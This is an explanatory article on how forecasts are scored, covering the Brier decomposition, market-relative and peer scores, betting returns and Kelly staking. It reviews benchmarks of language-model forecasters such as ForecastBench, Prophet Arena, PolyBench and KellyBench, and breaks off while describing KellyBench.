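Two forecasters with the same Brier score can have different faults. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

The calculation groups forecasts by stated probability. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, and half of the events happen.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
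|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

- Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the overall frequency times 1 minus that frequency, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so a lower number is better. The gap is 0.10 in one group and zero in the other, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.
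- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both gaps are 0.30, which gives 0.09.

The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.005 − 0.09 = 0.165. A forecaster who said 0.5 every time would have perfect reliability but no resolution, and would score 0.25.

Researchers use the split between reliability and resolution to find out why AI systems differ. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five arrangements of agents built on the same Claude model, using 100 Polymarket questions. They predicted in advance how each arrangement would affect reliability and resolution, and three of the five predictions held. But no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the sample was too small to rank them.

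### Easy questions flatter an average

By Brier score, the favourite buyer looks far better than the long-shot buyer.

| | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Expected Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite buyer | 0.0475 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.049 | about −2.1% |
| Long-shot buyer | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | +25% |

Nobody who knows only that the long-shot buyer's events happen a quarter of the time could improve on its forecasts. The favourite buyer's forecasts are wrong, but it gets the better score because events with a 95% chance are easier to predict than events with a 25% chance. The log score gives the same ranking, with −0.24 for the favourite buyer and −0.56 for the long-shot buyer.

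Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, they should skip everything between 10% and 90%. Stating a probability between 30% and 70% would worsen that average whatever the outcome.

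The choice of questions can affect Brier scores much more than the choice of model. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models the same 40 questions from the forecasting site Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. In two other sets of 40 questions, differences between questions accounted for 77% and 61%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, but if a benchmark gave its models different questions, the differences in their scores would mostly reflect the questions.

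### Comparing models with a base rate

A skill score corrects for easy questions by comparing a forecaster with a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score

A common reference is the base rate, a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happen. Against it, the long-shot buyer has a skill of zero, because it forecasts the base rate for its own questions, and the favourite buyer has a skill of −3%. The two are now ranked correctly, but the score still doesn't reflect the long-shot buyer's 25% edge, which can be detected only by using the market price as the reference.

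Li and colleagues apply the base-rate test to 3,000 yes/no questions in nine subject areas, drawn from more than 600,000 settled Polymarket markets. Four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models received only the question, without search tools or the market price. About half the questions had settled after June 2025.

| Model | Brier score, later questions | Base-rate Brier score | Skill score |
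|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

A Brier score of 0.19 compares well with the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%, but it is only modestly better than the score from always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from that constant forecast, and the smaller one was significantly worse. The constant forecast is a slightly demanding baseline, since nobody could have known the exact share of Yes outcomes in advance.

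Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. On matched questions, Opus 4.6 scored worse than Opus 4.1 by a small but statistically significant 0.009. The subject of the question made more difference than the model version. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, although there were only 34 geopolitics questions.

Murphy's decomposition shows how a Brier score can improve while forecasting gets weaker. The Opus models' score improved from 0.207 on questions that settled before 2025 to 0.193 on later ones. But resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, meaning the models had become worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Better calibration offset part of that loss. The uncertainty of the questions also fell, by 0.018, more than the whole improvement in the score.

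The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 without search, so it doesn't show what current systems with search can do. About 480 of the later questions had settled by Sonnet 4.6's training cutoff of January 2026, so the later set was not entirely new to that model, but it still did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

### Adjusting for difficulty

A skill score works well when all forecasters answer the same questions. AI benchmarks run for years, and models come and go, so two models may have no questions in common. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters, therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

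adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose model A averages 0.08 on questions with a difficulty of 0.06, and model B averages 0.15 on questions with a difficulty of 0.17. If the average difficulty is 0.12, their adjusted scores are 0.14 and 0.10, so model B is ahead.

Measuring a question's difficulty is the hard part. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two methods. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score. For questions generated from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, it fits a statistical model that estimates one effect for each question and one for each forecaster. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores, according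 to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent audit of the benchmark.

The audit also found two weaknesses. First, the published scores include the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which changes over time. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since July 2024. Second, the adjustment overcorrects. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07, so subtracting the full 0.10 favours forecasters who happened to get hard questions. Dominus estimates that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result.

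These details affect the claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute added that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

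Scoring forecasters against each other on the same questions avoids the need to estimate difficulty. Metaculus' peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.60, when the others' typical forecast was 0.50, earns about 18 points. In a similar comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

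Relative scores still give forecasters a reason to avoid some questions. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it is impossible, the forecaster can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster who usually gains more than that would lower their average by answering.

### Weighting questions by importance

An average Brier score gives every question the same weight, whether it concerns a football match or a war. Benchmarks often weight questions unequally without anyone having judged which ones matter more. ForecastBench averages market questions and data questions separately, then gives each average half the weight in the total score. The superforecasters have 57 settled market questions and 521 data questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each data question.

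The way researchers select questions has a similar effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv, where the true probabilities are available, so researchers can score only the avoidable error, (p − q)². For one test they spread 750 questions evenly across a range of probabilities, although most candidate questions lay near the ends. A constant forecast of 0.5 had an avoidable error of 0.075 when all questions had equal weight, and 0.096 when the weights reflected how common each kind of question was among the candidates. The average for 24 AI models rose only from 0.141 to 0.143.

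To weight questions by importance, someone must estimate the costs of a false alarm and a miss for each question. The ratio of the two costs determines the threshold that matters, and their sum is the weight. For the flood with costs of $1 million and $9 million, the threshold is 10% and the weight, in millions of dollars, is 10. A decision with costs of $1,000 and $9,000 has the same threshold but a weight of 0.01.

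The evaluator has to fix the weights before the outcomes are known, or the score stops being proper. Suppose an evaluator counts a flood question ten times as heavily if the flood happens, because people care about floods. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% then gets the best expected weighted Brier score by stating 53%.

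## Scoring a forecast against the market price

Evaluators can correct a Brier score for the difficulty of the questions by using the market price as the reference forecast:

market-relative score = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

Here b is the market price, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The first term is the price's Brier score and the second is the forecaster's, so a positive result means the forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was. With a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.80, the score is +0.12 if the event happens (0.16 − 0.04) and −0.28 if it does not (0.36 − 0.64).

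Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this measure the Alpha Score in Foresight Arena. They use the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices on Polymarket at the forecast deadline as the market price. A forecaster who copies that price scores zero on every question, whatever the outcome. The score is proper because forecasters can't change the market price's Brier score and can improve their Alpha Score only by lowering their own Brier score.

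If q is the true probability, both Brier scores contain the same unavoidable error, q(1 − q). It cancels, which leaves

expected score = (b − q)² − (p − q)²

| | Price's squared error | Forecast's squared error | Expected market-relative score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite buyer | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | −0.0012 | 0.049 |
| Long-shot buyer | 0.0025 | 0 | +0.0025 | 0.188 |

The favourite buyer's forecast of 0.99 is four points too high, which is worse than the market price of 0.97, which is two points too high. The long-shot buyer corrects a price that is five points too low. The long-shot buyer therefore ranks first on the market-relative score, as it does by edge, but last on the Brier score.

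### Profitable forecasts with negative scores

The expected score also equals 2(p − b)(q − m), where m is the midpoint between the price and the forecast. If the forecast is above the price, buying makes money on average when the true probability is also above the price, but the expected score is positive only when the true probability is above the midpoint.

In the example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster says 90%, the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 60%. The true chance is above the price, so a buyer makes 0.10 per contract on average. But it is below 0.70, the midpoint between the price and the forecast, so the expected score is −0.08. A forecast of 0.70 would lead to the same purchase and have an expected score of zero.

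If a trader buys one contract at every price from b up to p, the average price paid is the midpoint of b and p, and the total profit is half the market-relative score. A real trader with a small order pays b for every contract, so the score is based on a higher price than the market price.

Trading costs can also cause the opposite error, where a forecast has a positive expected score but trading on it loses money. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, the midpoint was 0.30, but a buyer paid about 0.335 after the fee. If the true chance was 32%, a forecast of 0.32 would have had an expected score of 0.0004, but a buyer would have lost money on average.

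The score also depends on the gap between price and truth in percentage points, while the return on a bet depends on their ratio. Here are three correct forecasts that each give a buyer an edge of 25%:

| Price | True probability and forecast | Edge | Expected market-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | +25% | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | +25% | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | +25% | 0.000025 |

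An average score over many questions therefore mostly reflects questions priced in the middle of the range. Skill at pricing very unlikely events barely affects the average, no matter how profitable that skill is.

### How many questions it takes

When the squares in the market-relative score are multiplied out, the x² terms cancel:

score = b² − p² + 2(p − b)x

Only x is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so

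variance of the score = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The score's variance is zero for a forecaster who copies the price and grows with the distance between forecast and price. For the long-shot buyer, the standard deviation is 0.043, about 17 times the expected score of 0.0025, so results from a few dozen questions are almost no evidence of its skill.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov turn the variance into a sample size. To detect a true average score of s, an evaluator needs about

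n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² ÷ s²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. The paper assumes that events happen half the time and that forecasts differ from prices by 15 percentage points.

| True average score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

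These figures assume a 15-point gap between forecast and price, whatever the size of the advantage. If the forecasts are exactly right, the expected advantage is the square of the gap, so an advantage of 0.01 requires a gap of only 10 points. The formula then gives about 620 questions instead of 1,392. A forecaster who differs from the price by 15 points but gains only 0.01 is adding errors as well as information, and the errors make the skill harder to detect.

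The long-shot buyer would need about 1,860 questions to show that its forecasts beat the price, but only about 460 to show that its bets make money. Both tests have the same noise. The score depends on how far the true probability of 0.25 is from 0.225, the midpoint between the forecast and the price, while the profit depends on how far it is from the purchase price of 0.20.

The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent. Several markets on the same election provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated markets, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend wider margins of error in such cases. They also suggest scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market. This would raise the average score of an agent that often copies the price, but it wouldn't strengthen the evidence of skill, because questions on which the agent copies the price add nothing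 to the total score or its variance.

Foresight Arena's published leaderboard is a simulation of 50 rounds of seven questions each. According to the paper's results section, a random-number generator produced the scores and the model names are placeholders, although the introduction describes a live evaluation of five language models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov programmed three agents to estimate the true probability, and these agents gained between 0.003 and 0.005, too little to be statistically significant. The researchers promised live results in a later revision, but none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

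Two other simulated agents copied the price with random errors, and both scored below zero, which is worse than leaving the price unchanged. Errors that are unrelated to the truth lower the average score by their mean square, so random changes of five percentage points in either direction reduce it by 0.0025 per question.

### Copying the price on ForecastBench

Many AI systems on ForecastBench have done worse than the market price included in their prompts. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that most of the top models on market questions had access to the human crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the best of them had a Brier score of 0.109 on those questions, while the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating the price it was given.

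The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus compared the results on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

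The AIA system improved on the market price, with a Brier score of 0.075 against 0.096. But the test used questions that had already been settled, so the system's search results may have included information about some outcomes.

When all forecasters answer the same questions, the market-relative score ranks them in the same order as the Brier score, because each forecaster's Brier score is subtracted from the same number. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination, which used a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 included the price in the prompt.

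The two invented traders rank differently under the Brier score and the market-relative score only because they answer different questions. When all forecasters answer the same questions, both scores give the same ranking, but the market-relative score also shows who beat the market, because a score of zero means matching the market's accuracy. A leaderboard of Brier scores would have shown GPT-4o in first place without showing that it was less accurate than the market price.

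### Testing 527 forecasters at once

Dominus' August 2026 audit compared 527 ForecastBench entrants, each with at least 50 settled market questions, against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

The correction is necessary because some forecasters will beat the price by luck if enough of them try. Before it, two were significantly better:

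| | Average market-relative score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | +0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | +0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 | 0.017 |

The p-value is the chance that a forecaster no better than the price would get a result at least as good as the one observed. Dominus sets aside 437 entrants that were clearly worse than the price, which leaves 90. Two of the 90 passed a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate, which is about how many would pass if all 90 were exactly as good as the price.

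Dominus corrected for the 527 tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To pass alone, a forecaster would need a p-value below about 0.0001. But Dominus estimated p-values by resampling each entrant's questions 2,000 times, which couldn't produce a value below 0.0005, so no forecaster could have passed alone, however good it was. The absence of proven winners is therefore weak evidence that nobody beats the price, though the evidence that most entrants lose to it is much stronger.

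Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are a fair test for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out before the audit. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human benchmark before anyone knew the outcomes, although their sample is small. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for overtaking the superforecasters on market questions, and the August test must have included many of the same questions.

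The result also depends on which price is used as the reference. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but its calculation uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. Entrants would have had to look up the newer price themselves. In a simpler count that doesn't account for luck, 75% of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price, and 88% did no better than copying the newer one.

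For the superforecasters, the choice of price may matter even more. Dominus reports a Brier score of 0.083 for them against 0.100 for the market, an advantage of 0.017. Vaticinus, using almost the same questions, reports 0.087 against 0.131, a larger advantage of 0.044, probably because it used the older price. Comparing forecasts with prices from after they were made would be another test, closer to closing line value.

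### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report of parity compared AI systems with superforecasters, not with the market price, so it is compatible with the August audit. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The data therefore don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The superforecasters' advantage over the price is small and uncertain, so a system can be statistically indistinguishable from both.

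The claim of parity also concerns the overall score, which includes the data questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on those questions in May. A system could therefore reach overall parity while scoring worse than the market price on market questions. On market questions alone, only Cassi and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* to the use of human forecasts from 2024. According to Dominus, Good Judgment also pointed to a model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model could have copied the prices, but Dominus cautions that the correlation alone doesn't show how it reached its forecasts. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

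### Information the price lacks

A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have useful information. In the example from Gu and colleagues, the forecast was much too high, but it was on the right side of the price. Combining the two, with more weight on the price, would have given a better estimate than the price alone.

Vaticinus tested whether language models have information of this kind. For each model, it fitted one formula that predicted outcomes from the price and another that used both the price and the model's forecast, then compared their average log scores. A second input always improves the fit a little by chance, especially in small samples. After Vaticinus corrected for this, the models' forecasts improved the log score by only about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. The data covered 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May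 2026.

The same calculation gave an improvement of about 0.09 for individual superforecasters, based on a single round with 56 market questions. When Vaticinus compared people and models on those questions alone, the difference was 0.087 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.177), so its size is very uncertain.

Most of the models were answering fairly simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, many of which could search for information, averaged an advantage of 0.004, but most of it disappeared when Vaticinus left out their best round. The data also end before the strongest current models were released.

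### Metaculus' baseline and peer scores

Many forecasting questions have no market price, so Metaculus compares forecasts with other references. Its baseline score uses a coin toss. For a yes/no question, the formula is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the outcome)

On Metaculus' baseline score, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty about the right answer would score 100. According to Metaculus' FAQ, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of zero on events with a 50% chance, so the score depends heavily on the questions. The baseline score of Metaculus' top bots fell from 62 to 29 between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which Metaculus attributes to harder questions rather than worse bots.

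The peer score avoids this problem by using the other forecasters as the reference. With only two participants, it becomes a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(A's probability for the outcome ÷ B's probability for the outcome)

This score is the log-score counterpart of the market-relative score, with another forecaster in place of the price. A forecaster who copies the opponent scores zero. If the opponent is the market price, the favourite buyer has an expected score of −3.6 and the long-shot buyer +0.7. The long-shot buyer still ranks higher, as before, but the penalty for overconfidence is heavier.

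A peer score depends on the strength of the competition, so the same forecasts may score well against weak bots and poorly against professionals. A forecaster can also earn a good peer score by copying the median of all forecasters, which on Metaculus is usually more accurate than most individuals. The site therefore hides the median for the first part of many tournament questions.

### Bots against professional forecasters

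Metaculus uses head-to-head scores to compare a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better. Metaculus gives these results:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
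| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In the summer 2026 tournament, the professionals' lead shrank further, to the 0.26 points Wilson reports. For scale, suppose a perfect forecaster gives 50% to each of a series of events that have a 50% chance. An opponent who randomly says 21% or 79% loses about 20 points per question, while one who randomly says 42% or 58% loses about 1.3.

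In spring 2026 the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the two groups' average scores were nearly tied. Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

To account for luck among its 173 bots, Metaculus chose its ten-bot team by performance on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the team with the professionals on different questions. A bot that was lucky on the first set had no advantage on the second. ForecastBench's audit didn't separate the questions used to select Cassi from those used to evaluate it.

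The near tie was between the teams. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team. Combining forecasts may have helped the bots more than the professionals, who could see one another's forecasts and so may have had less to gain from averaging. The professionals also had three days for each question, while the bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

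Metaculus tries to avoid questions with close counterparts on prediction markets, so that bots can't do well by copying a price. Most of these questions therefore have no market price to compare the forecasts with, and the results don't show whether either team could beat a market.

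## Returns weighted by odds and stake

The simplest measure of how much money a bettor would have made is the flat-stake return, the average profit per unit staked when every bet is the same size. A market-relative score doesn't measure profit, which also depends on the odds and the stake.

One unit buys 1/b contracts at price b, so a winning bet gains 1/b − 1 and a losing bet loses 1. In the long run, the flat-stake return equals the average edge, which is −2.1% for the favourite buyer and +25% for the long-shot buyer. Unlike the market-relative score, this return fully counts skill at pricing cheap contracts.

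The drawback is that a few long-shot wins can dominate the result. A dollar buys 50 contracts at 0.02 but only two at 0.50.

| Price | Profit on a winning $1 bet | Standard deviation of profit, if the price is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | $0.03 | $0.18 |
| 0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.20 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.02 | $49.00 | $7.00 |

Suppose a bettor with no edge makes 100 bets of $1 each, 90 at a price of 0.50 and ten at 0.02, and wins half of the 90. If all ten long shots lose, the return on the 100 bets is −10%. If one wins, the return is +40%, and the chance of at least one win is about 18%. An evaluator can check whether a return depends on one lucky bet by removing the largest win and recalculating, although that is unfair to bettors whose skill lies in finding underpriced long shots.

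### Prophet Arena

For each market, the Prophet Arena benchmark has a simulated bettor spend a flat $1 on the contract with the higher expected payout according to the model. The bettor buys Yes if the model's probability for Yes divided by the Yes price is at least as high as the same ratio for No, and otherwise buys No. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports the average payout with the stake included, so 1 is break-even and 0.94 is a loss of 6%.

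The results cover 1,367 Kalshi events that settled before October 11, 2025. They contained 72,136 yes/no markets, and about three-quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news and prices. The paper's main comparison highlights five models, of which GPT-5 has the highest average payout, 0.943. The full results cover 23 models and variants, and there GPT-5 comes sixth. These are six of the 24 entries, counting the market baseline, which uses the price as its forecast:

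| Entry | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Average payout per $1 | Rank by payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but lost less money than Grok-4, which was among the most accurate. Much of the difference between the accuracy and payout rankings could be luck. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's payout, 0.889 to 1.075, includes both break-even and the market baseline.

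None of the 23 models broke even, partly because the betting rule requires a $1 bet on every market. Even when the forecast and the price nearly agree, the bettor pays trading costs for little expected gain.

The market baseline shows roughly what betting without an opinion costs. Its forecast always equals the price, so the two contracts tie and a tie-break rule decides which one it buys. The rule in the main text would make it buy Yes every time, while a version in the appendix would make it buy No. Either way, its 10% loss reflects trading costs, luck and any general bias in the prices. Nine models lost less, which is weak evidence that their forecasts contained useful information.

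### PolyBench

A flat stake also ignores how sure the forecaster is. Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), in *PolyBench*, tested a measure in which the stake grows with the model's stated confidence:

confidence-weighted return = total profit ÷ total amount invested

Seven models made 36,165 predictions about Polymarket questions, using prices and news collected between February 6 and 12, 2026. For each prediction that led to a trade, the researchers simulated a purchase from the sellers' offers recorded at that moment. The simulated buyer took the cheapest offer first and moved on to more expensive ones when it ran out. These are the results with a base stake of $10:

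| Model | Directional accuracy | Unweighted return | Confidence-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −15.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −19.4% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −15.3% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −12.4% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −26.1% | −25.2% |

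The two models with the highest directional accuracy, another name for the win rate, were the only ones to make money. Among the rest, accuracy was a poor predictor of losses. Trinity Large was wrong more often than right but lost about half as much as GPT-OSS-120B, which was right 58% of the time.

Weighting by confidence improved every model's return, by 0.9 to 6.5 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have some ability to identify which of their predictions are right. The models may also have been more confident about favourites, so that weighting moved money away from long shots, which tend to lose more per dollar. The confidence levels were poorly calibrated. Average confidence was between 0.81 and 0.87 for all seven models, and Trinity Large had the highest.

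A few long-shot wins also affected these returns. Some single trades gained more than 1,000%, which is possible only at prices below about 0.09. MiMo-V2-Flash's average return per trade was 0.02 times the standard deviation of those returns. Each model made about 5,200 predictions. Even if every prediction had led to an independent trade, the average return would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the profit could be luck.

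The benchmark's annualised returns, 4,067% for MiMo-V2-Flash and −9,537% for MiniMax-M2.5, are less credible. They are the unweighted returns multiplied by about 365, as if every position had lasted one day.

In the simulated purchases, returns depended on the size of the stake. They held up for base stakes of up to $100, but larger stakes used up the cheapest offers, and by $1,000 the profits of both successful models had shrunk sharply. A return measured with $10 bets may therefore not be achievable with much larger ones. Fees also reduce returns. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four recorded Kalshi episodes with fees included and found that indiscriminate trading could do badly because of fees and losses at settlement, while a simple rule-based strategy that allowed for fees could remain competitive in volatile episodes.

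### The Kelly stake

Stakes in Prophet Arena and PolyBench don't depend on earlier results. A real bettor has a limited bankroll, so gains and losses compound. Someone who loses 50% and then gains 50% has three-quarters of the original money, although the average return is zero. Log growth, the average change in the logarithm of the bankroll per bet, accounts for this compounding.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake maximises it. Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll on a contract at price b. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(1 − b)/b, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the true probability is q, then

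log growth = q ln(1 + f(1 − b)/b) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake:

f = (q − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Nobody knows q, so a bettor has to use the stated probability p instead. Putting f = (p − b)/(1 − b) back into the two multipliers gives a simple result:

- a win multiplies the bankroll by p/b
- a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − b)

The logarithm of the first is ln p − ln b, and the logarithm of the second is ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − b). In both cases the log of the bankroll changes by the forecaster's log score minus the market's. A Kelly bettor's money therefore grows in the long run only if the forecasts have a better average log score than the prices paid.

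At full Kelly stakes, the two invented traders fare very differently:

| | Stake | After a win | After a loss | Log growth per bet | Typical bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite buyer | two-thirds | × 1.021 | × 0.333 | −0.036 | 3% of the start |
| Long-shot buyer | 6.25% | × 1.25 | × 0.9375 | +0.0074 | 209% of the start |

Twenty straight wins multiply the favourite buyer's bankroll by 1.5. One loss then cuts it by two-thirds, to half the original amount. The favourite buyer loses one bet in 20 but would need 54 wins in a row to recover from a single loss.

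Returns on flat stakes don't show how dangerous the favourite buyer's overconfidence is. The buyer would lose about two cents per dollar staked whether it stated a probability of 0.98 or 0.999, because it would make the same purchase either way. With Kelly stakes, the stated probability also determines how much it bets.

The earlier example of a 90% forecast, a price of 0.50 and a true chance of 60% makes the same point. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* uses the same numbers and adds a second forecaster, who says 45% and has a better Brier score but loses money. The last two columns show what happens with Kelly stakes:

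| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Flat-stake return | Kelly stake | Log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | −20% | 10% on No | −0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | +20% | 80% on Yes | −0.291 |

The 90% forecast earns 20% at flat stakes, but a bettor who believed it and used the Kelly criterion would stake 80% of the bankroll each time and soon lose almost everything. Log growth and the Brier score rank the two forecasts in the same order.

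Even a bettor with a real edge can stake too much. The long-shot buyer's growth depends on its stake as follows:

| Stake | Share of bankroll | Log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 1.6% | +0.0033 |
| Half Kelly | 3.1% | +0.0056 |
| Full Kelly | 6.25% | +0.0074 |
| Double Kelly | 12.5% | +0.0012 |
| 2.4 times Kelly | 15% | −0.0044 |

Betting half the Kelly stake gives three-quarters of the maximum growth, while betting twice the Kelly stake gives almost none. Since an estimated probability may be too high, professional bettors usually stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. For the favourite buyer, quarter Kelly raises the growth rate from −0.036 to −0.004 per bet, but it can't make the bets profitable.

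Detecting skill from log growth takes a longer record than detecting it from flat-stake profit. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, it would take about 1,760 bets to show that the long-shot buyer's bankroll grows at full Kelly stakes, compared with about 460 to show a profit at flat stakes. The Kelly formula assumes that each bet settles before the next one begins, so bettors with several open positions, especially related ones, need smaller stakes.

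### KellyBench

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could grow a bankroll by betting on football over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model went through the season one matchday at a time, with access to match results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and real bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It could write and run code to build a statistical model, and it could bet on the result of a match or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. After each matchday, the environment settled the bets and supplied the new results.

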